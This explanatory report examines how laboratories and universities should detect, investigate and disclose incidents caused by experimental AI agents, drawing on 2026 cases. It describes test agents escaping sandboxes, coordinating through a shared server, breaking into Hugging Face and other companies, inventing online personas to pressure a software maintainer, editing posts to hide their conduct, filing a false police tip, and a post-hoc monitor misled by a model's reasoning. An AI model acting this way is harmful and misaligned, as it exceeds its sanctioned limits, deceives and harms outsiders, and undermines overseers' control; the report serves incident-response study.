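# How research institutions should investigate and report incidents caused by experimental AI

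## What counts as an incident with an experimental AI system?

An experimental AI system is a model that its developers or outside researchers are still building, testing or studying. The term also covers a released model when a laboratory runs it in a research configuration that is not available to the public. Companies, universities and government testing bodies run such systems every day, mostly without trouble, but in 2026 several AI developers and one government body disclosed that systems under test had acted against outside people and organisations. Other fields have long-established procedures for dealing with accidents and misconduct in research, but such procedures are still new in AI.

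In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models for dangerous abilities, set AI agents a hacking exercise on a simulated network. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test machine on 28 July, and colleagues found that an agent had been trying to get malicious code into a real, public software project. The agent had invented several people online and used them to press the project's maintainer, who decides which changes go in, to accept the code. The maintainer refused. AISI stopped every run within an hour of the alert and has found no resulting harm in the real world, so whether the event counts as an incident depends on the definition.

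### Harm, or a broken limit

The usual starting point is a pair of definitions from the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, define an AI incident as an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" one of four kinds of harm:

- injury to people's health;
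- disruption of critical infrastructure;
- violations of human rights, or of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights;
- harm to property, communities or the environment.

An AI hazard is an event that "could plausibly lead to" any of these harms. Perset and Aranda therefore class a near miss, an event that could have caused harm but did not, as a hazard. A system need not be on the market to cause an incident, as in their example of a developer that infringes copyright while training a model. They also count financial loss and damage to an organisation's reputation as harm to property.

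These definitions leave it unclear how to classify a case in which a system breaks its limits but hurts nobody. The AISI case is a hazard on a strict reading, but an incident if the working time that the maintainer and the hosting site lost counts as a financial harm. The OECD's AI Incidents Monitor, which uses software to classify the news stories it gathers, has been inconsistent. The OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026) classed an intrusion by OpenAI's test agents into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, as an incident because it disrupted critical infrastructure. Ten days later, the OECD's *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches* (2026) classed a group of OpenAI events as a hazard because no harm had been realised, although its summary listed a breach at Hugging Face. The OECD's *AI Models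 Exploit Security Vulnerabilities During Testing, Raising Safety Concerns* (2026) then classed the AISI case as an incident "despite no successful harm". The OECD does not treat these machine-written labels as its official view, so they are poor authority on what the definitions mean, but they do suggest that the definitions do little to constrain someone who has to apply them quickly.

Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, use a different definition, which counts near misses as incidents alongside events that caused harm. They include near misses because most of the events people can learn from hurt nobody. In one hospital study they cite, 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm. They use "hazard" to mean a flaw in the system that exists before anything has happened, which differs from the OECD's use of the word. They noted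 that no consensus definition of an AI incident existed as of July 2025.

*A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (Bouke, 2026) defines an incident as a publicly documented event in which an agent produced, or attempted, an effect outside the scope its operator had sanctioned, whether or not it caused harm. Bouke found 22 incidents between January 2025 and September 2026. Eighteen took place in evaluations or internal tests, three involved agents that reached public services from a training or evaluation environment, and one happened in ordinary deployment. The count for ordinary deployment is probably too low, because Bouke included only events with a first-hand report from a developer, evaluator or public authority, and left out those known only from the press.

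For a laboratory, a breach of the limits set for an AI system is a better trigger than harm. Staff can often tell from their own records, within minutes or hours, that an agent has exceeded its limits, whereas harm to strangers may take weeks to establish and may depend on luck. AISI wrote that in several of its cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance. An incident is therefore best defined as an event in which an AI system caused harm *or* acted outside its limits. By that definition, the AISI case is an incident and, in terms of harm, also a near miss.

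This approach works only if somebody has set the limits. AISI had not told its agents to leave real people alone, because it had not thought models with alignment training would need that instruction. A harder example comes from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI harms. During a test at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, researchers instructed a model to escape a confined environment and send one of them a message. It did so, then posted details of its escape on several public websites. Only the posting was outside the assignment, and a laboratory with no written statement of the assignment would struggle to say where the incident began.

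An escape-like event is one in which a system reaches networks, accounts or machines that its operators meant to keep it from, either by breaking a barrier or by finding a path that someone left open. The Hugging Face intrusion began with a broken barrier. IAPS's *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* reports that OpenAI's models exploited a previously unknown flaw in the software that confined them. In an Anthropic case, the path was already open. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* recounts that the instructions said there was no internet access when there was, and that the model treated the real systems it encountered as part of the exercise. AISI's agents fit neither description, because AISI had deliberately given them internet access, and it insists that no model escaped. Bouke nevertheless includes AISI's case among the 19 of 22 incidents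 that involved an open route to the internet, so that figure is not a count of escapes.

None of this amounts to "loss of control" as *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) defines it, following the International AI Safety Report. The term applies when AI systems are running beyond anyone's control and regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. AISI regained control by ending the runs and isolating the machines.

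### Why laboratories test without the filters

An agent is an AI model given tools, such as a browser or a command line, and left to carry out a task over many steps. A chatbot's failure may fit into one question and answer. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026), which drew on 23 experts, describes an agent's failure as a sequence of reasoning steps, tool uses, memory reads and effects on the surroundings, which a report has to reconstruct in order. The transcript is the stored record of this sequence, including the agent's instructions, written reasoning, actions and results.

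An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. In AISI's evaluation, each agent had to solve a security challenge, such as finding a protected piece of data. AISI ran the exercise 122 times across seven models. The agents worked inside a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to limit what a system can reach. AISI built its sandbox from virtual machines (computers simulated in software), which separated the agents from the institute's other systems.

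Released models usually have filters that block dangerous requests and actions. As a trusted partner of the developers, AISI can have these filters switched off, which is called running the model with reduced safeguards. It did so here because, when a model fails to complete an attack with the filters on, the tester cannot tell whether it lacked the ability or a filter stopped it. That difference matters to anyone who must plan for someone getting past the filters. AISI also gave the agents internet access, because a capable human attacker would have it and the agents needed to download tools.

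A tester who switches off a model's filters and gives it internet access can be criticised for connecting the most dangerous version of the system to the outside world. AISI accepts much of this criticism. It had judged the risk acceptable with earlier models and, by its own account, did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as the models improved. But a laboratory can switch off the filters and still keep the network closed or tightly restricted, and AISI already used fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations. The July case is much stronger evidence against combining reduced safeguards with internet access than against reducing safeguards alone. It is also a poor guide to how the same models behave in public use, where the filters are on and AISI reports no clear sign of similar conduct.

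### How a research incident differs from a product failure

People harmed by a faulty product usually know whose product it is, but Hugging Face did not know whose AI agent had broken into its systems. When it disclosed on 16 July 2026 that an autonomous agent had been inside part of its production systems, it could not identify the agent's owner or the model behind it, according to the software company Elcomsoft. Five days later, OpenAI said that the agent was its own and identified the model. OpenAI had found no evidence of the escape until 18 or 19 July, according to IAPS, which was after Hugging Face's disclosure and about a week after the attack began.

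The people affected had also never agreed to take part. Customers accept terms of use and have somewhere to complain. Wei and Heim cite a European Commission poll in which consumers with a faulty product went to the retailer or service provider 81% of the time and to a government agency 10% of the time. A stranger whom a test agent singles out has no retailer to go to. Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student in Texas, came across the malicious code in the AISI case while looking for projects that might improve his chances of an internship. He posted a warning, and two accounts, both run by the agent, argued in detail that he was wrong. In a Reuters story republished by Carrier Management (2026), Demir said that he had begun to doubt himself, and that he thought his opponent was human until AISI contacted him. Researchers who experiment on people ordinarily ask for consent, but nobody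 asked Demir because nobody had planned to experiment on him.

The institution that ran the test also holds nearly all the evidence. A victim can see what reached its own systems, but the agent's instructions, the state of the filters and the written reasoning are in the laboratory's files. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) point out in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* that existing incident reporting relies largely on public information and so leaves out the reasoning records that would help to explain an agent's behaviour. AISI, for example, could report that its agent had considered taking on a new identity, which no outsider could see. Public traces may also mislead. After Demir challenged it, AISI's agent edited its earlier posts to look harmless, and the law firm Lowenstein Sandler warns that an autonomous system can in this way create and alter the material that investigators would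 normally rely on.

Existing reporting channels also fit such events badly because security reports are designed for cases with an attacker and a victim. Pustozerova and colleagues distinguish safety, which protects outsiders from an AI system, from security, which protects the AI system from malicious outsiders. The Hugging Face intrusion was an ordinary break-in from the victim's side and a safety failure from OpenAI's. Anyone who filed it only as a break-in would have looked for a criminal instead of a safety failure.

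### Cause, fault and warning

An institution that discovers an incident has to learn the cause, judge whether anyone did wrong, and warn those at risk. These tasks need different evidence and take different amounts of time, and an institution can easily focus on one and neglect the others.

Ezell and colleagues sort the conditions that produce an incident into three groups: system factors, such as training and design; contextual factors, such as the task and the tools; and cognitive errors, where the agent misreads its situation or decides badly. AISI's own list of conditions includes an open internet connection, monitoring not designed for the purpose, and a misconfigured prompt that in some runs made the task look impossible by permitted means. Some agents misbehaved even with correct instructions, so the prompt does not fully explain what happened.

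A person is at fault if they broke a rule, took a risk that no competent colleague would have taken, or hid what had happened. Anyone accused must be able to see the evidence and answer it. An incident may have well-understood causes without anyone being at fault. A researcher can also be at fault when no incident occurs, for example by knowingly opening a forbidden connection that the agent happens not to use.

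An institution can warn those affected before either question is answered. GitHub, which hosted the software project, needed to know that an agent was running false accounts on its site, and the project's maintainer needed to know who had been writing to them. AISI told GitHub, and worked with it to notify the users concerned, before publishing its account on 4 August. When it published, AISI still could not say whether or when the agent had understood that it was dealing with real people.

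The tasks can also interfere with one another. Wei and Heim reviewed incident reporting in nine safety-critical American industries and found that few systems are built for both learning and accountability, because the two goals require opposite designs. People will not volunteer information if they expect to be fined for it. Wei and Heim suggest that pursuing both goals may require separate systems. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025), a later OECD paper, does not resolve this conflict. It lists 29 criteria for describing an incident but expressly offers no guidance on what to do after one.

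Laboratories can borrow from four existing models, each developed for one of these tasks. Universities hold research misconduct inquiries to judge fault, typically whether a named researcher fabricated, falsified or plagiarised work. Biological laboratories use biosafety incident reporting for spills, exposures and escaped organisms, mainly to warn and protect people who may have been exposed. No-blame reporting, best known from the confidential system that NASA runs for American aviation, is used to find causes by shielding those who report from most penalties. AI incident databases collect accounts of many events so that researchers can learn from the patterns among them.

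## What happened in the research incidents of 2026, and how were they discovered?

Between July and October 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and AISI each disclosed that models under test had acted against people or organisations outside the laboratory. The incidents did not become public in the order they happened. The oldest dates from January, but Anthropic did not find it until August. How each institution found out matters as much as what the agents did, because nobody can contain an incident or warn its victims until they know about it.

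### OpenAI and Hugging Face

OpenAI published *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* on 26 August 2026 with a technical report that gives the most detailed timeline of any of these cases. The agents worked in a research environment with restricted internet access, and many fetched the software they needed from an internal package server. According to the report, an agent first wrote a stray file to that server on 20 April. On 8 May, an agent whose training task depended on files it could not reach tried and failed to get onto the internet through the server. Four days later, another agent left a note there asking whether anyone had a file it was missing. Other agents found such notes and added their own, using the server as a message board.

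The earliest sighting by staff that OpenAI records was around 26 May, when an internal team saw an agent using the message board and instances of forbidden internet access. That same day, agents in unrelated research wrote files to Hugging Face, using access tokens that the site's users had accidentally exposed online. OpenAI has no evidence that this led to the July intrusion, but it is the earliest confirmed case of the agents writing to an outside platform, 46 days before they broke into Hugging Face's own systems.

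On 27 June a security monitoring tool detected scanning on the research network. Responders traced it to a run of ExploitGym, a test of whether models can find and use security flaws, and saw that the agents were using the package server both as a message board and as a route to other machines. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. OpenAI does not give their reasons. By then the agents had held administrator rights on the server for at least several hours, but OpenAI did not discover this for another eight days.

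OpenAI found out because heavy use by the agents made the server unavailable late on 4 July. The responders who came to restore it on 5 July found an administrator account that no member of staff had created. They opened a security incident, took the server offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. By 6 July they had a rebuilt server running and had reported the flaw to the software's maker. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July. OpenAI writes that the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board at the time or understand the importance of the agents' communication. The responders of 27 June had seen the board, but what they learned had evidently not reached those leaders a week later.

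At 00:06 on 8 July (all of OpenAI's times are in UTC), agents were on the internet again. On 9 July they broke into an application run by a customer of the cloud company Modal. Between 11 and 13 July they compromised Hugging Face, where they expected to find answers to the test. They ran commands on 41 of its production machines and downloaded four private code repositories.

Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself, and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. On 19 July, at 12:03, OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual activity linked to the package server. The activity came from test runs later than the attack on Hugging Face, in which agents were breaking into OpenAI's own research network. Responders began stopping the runs at 17:37, more than five and a half hours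 after the alert. In the meantime, the agents had taken control of more machines, and one agent had solved its assigned exercise three minutes before the shutdown began.

OpenAI connected its agents to the Hugging Face incident on 20 July, when responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service. They contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response and had come across the name of OpenAI's package server while investigating. OpenAI therefore needed the victim's evidence as well as its own to establish what had happened.

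OpenAI (2026) posted the first public account on 21 July, saying that its security team had discovered the anomalous activity internally. That is true of the 19 July alert, but the company did not disclose the 27 June alert, the outage or the decision to resume testing until five weeks after that post. In the technical report, OpenAI concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

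In an update on 28 July, OpenAI reported that the models had also used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services during the incident, and a few more accounts in other evaluations. Hugging Face published a 23-page report at about the same time, and Fortune (2026) described heavy pressure on OpenAI from security researchers and executives to say more. OpenAI was still working on containment well after the first shutdown. It stopped all work with the main model involved on 25 July, and on 29 July it shut down another version from the same family that it had overlooked.

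### Anthropic's searches of its own records

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review the company began on 23 July in response to OpenAI's announcement two days earlier. Staff looked for past tests in which Claude had reached the internet from an environment that should have been sealed. They found suspicious transcripts on the first day and immediately stopped all cyber evaluations, before they knew whether anyone had been harmed. By Friday 24 July, they had identified three incidents among 141,006 runs. They notified the affected organisations on Monday 27 July and published on 30 July.

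All three took place in test environments supplied by Irregular, a company that builds cybersecurity evaluations. The internet connection that Claude's instructions ruled out was open because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. The incidents involved six runs:

- In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. It took credentials and reached a database holding several hundred rows of live data.
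- In one run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software registry. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One of them belonged to a security company, whose credentials the model then used to go further into its systems.
- In one run, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after concluding that the company was real.

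The earliest incident dated from April. Anthropic had reached two of the three victims by the time it published, and neither had noticed anything. The registry's automated defences had removed the malicious package, but this did not lead anyone to Anthropic. Anthropic's own files contained evidence that nobody had read. In all four Opus 4.7 runs, the model's written reasoning included, at some point, a statement that the target was a real system. Anthropic acknowledges that it and Irregular could have reviewed transcripts and network logs more thoroughly, and that real-time monitoring would have helped reveal the fault sooner.

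The first search, which relied on an AI agent to find the relevant records, was also incomplete. It missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Anthropic explained in September that staff came across the missing set in August while assembling material for METR, an outside evaluator due to investigate the incidents. The set contained a fourth incident, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into a third party's systems in January. The environment came from the same supplier and had the same kind of fault.

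Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, this time including many tests unrelated to hacking. A first pass looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity. This is much better evidence than the July review, though finding four incidents that were already known is a modest test of the method. The search would also have missed any incident that left no trace of the kind the first pass looked for.

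A narrower check found milder problems. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August, reports that in recent internal evaluations, models the company had not yet released used several faults in how staff had set up the sandboxes, without compromising any outside system. These events are near misses by the definitions used here, and they would have gone unnoticed without the search.

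The September account also made the known incidents look worse. In July, Anthropic had said that the Opus 4.7 case involved stolen credentials and access to a database. In September, it added that the model had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. It also withdrew its earlier suggestion that the models had simply mistaken real systems for simulated ones, saying it should not have based such strong claims on the models' own statements. Anthropic says the first analysis was weak because the company wanted to disclose quickly. Accepting a weaker analysis for the sake of speed seems reasonable, since the victims learned of the intrusions within days of their discovery, but it makes a first report of this kind a poor basis for judging how serious an incident was.

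### The UK AI Security Institute

AISI found its incident while the agents were still running. The agents acted against outsiders from 25 to 28 July. One of them used Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from, to get around restrictions on GitHub, and general security monitoring flagged the traffic on the morning of 28 July. The team running the evaluation began reading the agent's records within minutes, which helped AISI end every run within the hour.

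The alert concerned a single test machine. Over the following hours and days, AISI used automated scans and expert readers to review all 122 runs, and found 19 actions outside the permitted scope, in 10 runs. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (23 October 2026) reports that nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs, or about one in five, included such actions. GPT-5.6 Sol took them in one of its 35 runs.

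The review therefore uncovered most of the affected runs, not the alert. Without purpose-built monitoring, the activity might have lasted longer if the agent had routed its traffic less conspicuously.

Outsiders had also noticed a problem. Demir, the student in Texas, must have posted his warning before AISI ended the runs, because the agent's false accounts replied to him. But neither he nor the project's maintainer could trace the code to a government laboratory.

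The timing is awkward for AISI because its agents began acting against outsiders four days after OpenAI described how its own test agents had broken into another company. Anthropic had halted its cyber evaluations in response to OpenAI's announcement, but did not say so publicly until 30 July. AISI said in its report, a week after the alert, that it was auditing past evaluations for similar behaviour.

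### Meta

Much less is public about Meta's case. According to a Meta statement quoted in The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), a Reuters story, a misconfiguration by Irregular gave one of Meta's models internet access during a test, and the model exploited a flaw in a third-party service. A letter to Meta from Senator Blunt Rochester's office (2026) dates the disclosure to 5 August and identifies the model as Muse Spark 1.1. The company it attacked remained unnamed. Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* cites a person familiar with the matter who said the model also changed the victim's internal systems.

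Irregular told Reuters that Meta's case involved the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had disclosed the week before. If so, one supplier's fault led to intrusions by models from two developers. Anthropic's fourth incident shows that its tests with Irregular had this kind of problem as early as January, but neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew about it until July. Meta's quoted statement gives no date for the intrusion or its discovery, so it is unclear whether Meta discovered the intrusion on its own or learned of it through Irregular or Anthropic.

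### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

The last case had the mildest effects and was among the slowest to come to light. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model, was inventing and carrying out tasks on randomly chosen web pages as part of an automated exercise. One was a Philadelphia Police Department page asking the public for information about an unsolved killing. The model filled in the page's form, claiming to remember someone near the scene. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that it had told Claude not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not prohibited filling in forms.

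The police did not notice the tip because their system marked it as spam and never forwarded it to investigators. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that the department learned of the tip when Anthropic contacted them on Wednesday 7 October, and then found it in their records. It is less certain when Anthropic discovered the tip. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), which relies on a local television station, gives the date as 28 September.

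Going by those dates, Anthropic took 72 days to find the tip and another nine to tell the police, 81 days in all. The police called the delay "unacceptable", and The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reported that they were criticising the two months Anthropic took to report the incident. Most of the delay was in detection, so the criticism is better aimed there. But the nine days are also hard to defend, because the police had a false statement in a murder file. Anthropic had taken only three days to notify the companies hacked by its models.

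The tip was one of several cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October. Claude had also run commands on outside servers by exploiting basic flaws, and had worked around restrictions to reach data that required a fee or an access token. Some of the websites involved belonged to federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House. The company withheld the organisations' names, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. It judged that the cases had minimal real-world effects and were much less severe than the earlier intrusions.

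That judgement may explain why the tip did not surface sooner. It was seven weeks old when Anthropic reported that its search of 481 million transcripts had found nothing else as serious as the four intrusions. A search for incidents as serious as hacking can miss a false statement to the police. Anthropic has since turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

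### How long each stage took

The table lists the dates that the institutions and news reports have given. "Detection" means when the institution running the test, or its developer, recognised that something had gone wrong in the events it later disclosed. For OpenAI this is the alert of 19 July, although staff had seen warning signs long before.

| Case | First warning | First outside effect | Detection | Containment | Notice to those affected | Publication |
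|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | About 26 May (staff observation); 27 June (alert) | 26 May (files written to Hugging Face); 11 July (Hugging Face compromised) | 19 July; link to Hugging Face made 20 July | Runs stopped from 19 July; last related model shut down 29 July | 20 July | 21 July |
| Anthropic, first three incidents | None reported before the review | April (earliest) | 24 July | 23 July (all cyber evaluations stopped) | 27 July; one victim not yet reached by 30 July | 30 July |
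| Anthropic, fourth incident | None reported before the review | January | August | 23 July, with the others | By 9 September | 9 September |
| AISI | 28 July | 25 July | 28 July | 28 July, within about an hour | GitHub by 4 August | 4 August |
| Meta | No date given | No date given | No date given | No date given | No date given | 5 August |
| Anthropic, false police tip | None reported | 18 July | 28 September | Internet access cut for internal evaluations, announced 9 October | 7 October | 9 October |

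The intervals that follow from these dates are:

| Case | Outside effect to detection | Detection to notice | Detection to publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face (from 11 July) | 8 days | 1 day | 2 days |
| Anthropic, first three incidents | 12 to 16 weeks for the earliest | 3 days | 6 days |
| Anthropic, fourth incident | 6 to 8 months | Under 6 weeks | Under 6 weeks |
| AISI | Up to 3 days | Within 7 days for GitHub | 7 days |
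| Anthropic, false police tip | 72 days | 9 days | 11 days |

Most of the delay came before detection. Once an institution knew that it had a serious incident, it usually told the victims within days and the public within about a week. Finding the incident took from three days to more than half a year. Institutions caught only two cases quickly, and in both, an agent did something that looked like an ordinary security problem on the institution's own network. When the agent used an open connection and caused no problems there, nobody read the record for months.

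OpenAI began stopping the runs on 19 July. That was a same-day response if measured from 19 July, but it came 22 days after the 27 June alert, which concerned the same kind of evaluation and the same server. Hugging Face was compromised two weeks after that alert. Stopping the run in June might not have prevented the intrusion, because the agents used a different flaw in July. However, OpenAI reports that the research model behind most of the attack had gone through training while the message board and the unintended internet access were available, so the weeks without intervention may have contributed to the attack.

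The containment times are not directly comparable. AISI's hour covers the time from the alert until all the runs had ended, whereas OpenAI's five and a half hours cover only the time until the shutdown began. Containment time hardly applies to Anthropic's intrusions, because those runs had long finished and stopping the evaluations could only prevent new incidents.

### Who noticed

Victims did not reliably detect the incidents. Hugging Face, which has a security team, caught a large intrusion that lasted for days. The two companies that Anthropic reached had noticed nothing, though at least one of the three victims had lost data. The police had a spam filter that happened to work. A laboratory that waits for complaints will hear mostly from technically capable organisations, and even they may not know whom to complain to.

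General security monitoring did better, producing the alert at AISI and both alerts at OpenAI. But it is designed to spot threats to an institution's own network, and in each of these cases it detected a side effect, such as a scan or unusual traffic, rather than the harm to outsiders. Its usefulness also depends on how staff respond. AISI's staff read the agent's records within minutes and stopped everything. After the first alert at OpenAI, staff found the right evaluation and saw what the agents were doing, but let the run continue.

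None of the institutions describes an agent monitor stopping one of these runs in progress, though there would often have been time to intervene. Anthropic says the runs in its four incidents involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work. It has since tested new monitors on the old transcripts and found that those able to block actions as they happen reliably catch the behaviour. Another kind, which reads transcripts afterwards for signs of sabotage or extreme recklessness, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing was real.

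Later searches uncovered the most incidents: all four of Anthropic's intrusions, the false tip, and most of the affected runs at AISI. Such searches need complete transcripts and someone with a reason to look. OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic's first review, and Anthropic found the gap in that review while preparing files for METR. By publishing, OpenAI helped Anthropic find incidents that the victims had missed, which is a strong practical argument for publishing early, even when the first account turns out to be incomplete.

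### What the disclosed cases leave out

These cases do not show how often such incidents happen. Anthropic's July review found six affected runs in 141,006, or about one in 23,500, while AISI found ten in 122. The difference in rates is weak evidence of how careful either institution was. Anthropic's total covers every run in which Claude could have obtained internet access, across many kinds of test, whereas AISI's covers runs on two versions of one difficult exercise, with the internet deliberately left open.

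The disclosed incidents also do not show which laboratories are safest. Anthropic has the longest list partly because it searched the most records and published what it found. A developer that has disclosed nothing may have had no incidents, may never have looked for them, or may have chosen not to report them. A lack of reports from outsiders does not show which explanation is correct, because many of the known victims did not know they had been affected.

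The detection times are probably too short as well, because they leave out incidents that remain undiscovered in unread transcripts. Incidents from the autumn of 2026 that take seven months to discover, as Anthropic's January case did, will not become public until well into 2027.

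## Does a research misconduct inquiry suit an AI incident at a university?

None of the incidents disclosed in 2026 came from a university, but university researchers run agents too. A university that discovers an incident may well use its research misconduct procedure, because that is how it already investigates its researchers. In the United States, this procedure follows a federal regulation, 42 CFR Part 93, which the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) revised in 2024.

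HHS's revised *Public Health Service Policies on Research Misconduct* (2024) binds any institution that seeks or receives biomedical or behavioural research money from the Public Health Service, a group of agencies that includes the National Institutes of Health. It covers industrial laboratories and independent researchers as well as universities. The Office of Research Integrity (2026), which oversees these cases for HHS, says the revised regulation has applied to all these institutions since 1 January 2026. An AI project with no link to such funding falls outside the regulation, although a university may still use the same procedure for it.

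### What the regulation counts as misconduct

Research misconduct means any of three things, in proposing, performing or reviewing research or in reporting its results:

- fabrication, which is making up data or results and recording or reporting them;
- falsification, which is manipulating materials, equipment or processes, or changing or omitting data, so that the record misrepresents the research;
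- plagiarism, which is taking another person's ideas, processes, results or words without giving proper credit.

Honest error and differences of opinion do not count as research misconduct. HHS's definition of research includes an "evaluation" meant to produce knowledge, so a test of an AI agent can count as research.

A finding also requires a significant departure from the accepted practices of the research community, and proof that the person acted intentionally, knowingly or recklessly. The institution must prove the allegation by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that it is more likely true than not. HHS defines recklessness narrowly, as "indifference to a known risk of fabrication, falsification, or plagiarism", so a researcher who ignores a known risk that an agent will break into a stranger's computer is not reckless in this sense.

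### From allegation to federal review

The table gives the stages and their current time limits.

| Stage | Who acts | Time limit | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allegation | Anyone, by any means of communication | Within six years of the alleged misconduct, with exceptions | An official of the institution or HHS learns of possible misconduct |
| Assessment | Research integrity officer or another designated official | None | Decision on whether to open an inquiry |
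| Inquiry | The same official, or a committee of experts | 90 days, or longer with documented reasons | Decision on whether to investigate |
| Investigation | Investigation committee | Begins within 30 days of that decision and ends within 180 days, unless extended | A report on each accused person |
| Finding | A deciding official, who cannot also be the research integrity officer | Within the same 180 days | Written decision |
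| Institutional appeal | Set by the institution | None | Finding upheld, changed or reversed |
| Federal review | Office of Research Integrity | None | Case closed, settled or followed by a federal finding |
| Federal appeal | Administrative law judge | Researcher appeals within 30 days; judge rules within 60 days of the last submission, or sets a new deadline | Recommended decision to the Assistant Secretary for Health |

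At the assessment stage, the research integrity officer asks whether the allegation fits the definition of misconduct, whether the regulation covers the research, and whether the allegation is specific and credible enough to point to evidence. The officer looks only at readily available information. HHS proposed a 30-day limit for this stage but dropped it, as Axios' *HHS updates rules for probing research misconduct* (2024) reports, and instead requires institutions to document the assessment so that HHS can review the case later.

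If the allegation passes, the university must promptly sequester the evidence, which means taking custody of it so that nobody can alter it. Staff collect the records, inventory them and store them securely, whenever possible before or at the same time as they tell the accused researcher about the allegation. Copies are acceptable if they are about as good as the originals as evidence, which matters for equipment that several groups share. The Office of Research Integrity's *Guidance on Research Records* (2025) recommends forensic copies of hard drives, and raw data files with their metadata instead of screenshots. It also calls for a chain of custody, a running record of who is responsible for the evidence and where it is. The university keeps the evidence for at least seven years after the case ends. HHS estimates that sequestering the records and opening an inquiry takes an institution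 160 hours of work.

The inquiry establishes only whether the allegation may have substance and cannot result in a finding of misconduct. During the investigation, the committee must interview the accused, the complainant and anyone else known to have relevant information. It records and transcribes every interview. The accused researcher receives the transcripts, can see the evidence the committee used, and has 30 days to comment on the draft report.

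The Office of Research Integrity then checks whether the university acted fairly and thoroughly. It can send the case back or make its own finding, and HHS can order a retraction, end a grant or recover money. A researcher can contest a federal finding before an administrative law judge, who reviews the written record and accepts no new evidence.

An inquiry and investigation that use all the time allowed last about 300 days, including the 30 days between them. The assessment and any appeal take additional time.

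Other systems define misconduct more broadly. The University of Zurich's Integrity Ordinance covers negligent as well as intentional violations of good scientific practice. It dates from September 2020, and neglected supervision may be a ground of responsibility, according to slides from the University of Zurich (2026). University of Zurich's *Integrity Proceedings Clear Adriano Aguzzi* describes a case that the university opened in spring 2024 and closed in 2026, after examining 36 publications. The university found scientifically relevant errors in seven, but neither intent nor negligence, and therefore no misconduct. It still instructed the professor to strengthen quality control. When SHK (2024), which coordinates Swiss higher education policy, described the system, Switzerland had no national centre for research integrity and each institution enforced the rules itself.

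### How the procedure would handle an agent's attack

Suppose a doctoral student at an American university had run AISI's hacking exercise, and the student's agent had also tried to get malicious code into a public software project. Sequestration would be the most useful part of the procedure. The university would secure the transcripts, the agent's instructions, the network logs, the exact version of the model and a copy of the sandbox from the run, which are the equivalents of laboratory notebooks and raw image files. The Office of Research Integrity wants records that let a reviewer trace a published figure back to its source data, and an investigator of an AI incident similarly needs to trace an outside effect back to an agent's action.

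A misconduct inquiry would need two changes to suit an AI incident. Under the regulation, a university sequesters evidence after an allegation has passed assessment, but the evidence of an AI incident needs protection before anyone knows whether there is a person to accuse. Automatic deletion may remove logs while an official is still deciding whether the incident meets the definition of misconduct. The developer of the model may also hold some of the evidence. The university must take reasonable steps to make its members cooperate, including its contractors' employees, but the developer is often neither a member nor a contractor. A university would do better to agree on access to the developer's records before it begins testing.

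The procedure also protects the accused student, who would receive written notice of the allegation, see the evidence and have a chance to answer it. If the university found no misconduct, it would have to make reasonable efforts to restore the student's reputation if asked. These protections matter when an incident has made the news and the most junior person involved is the easiest to blame.

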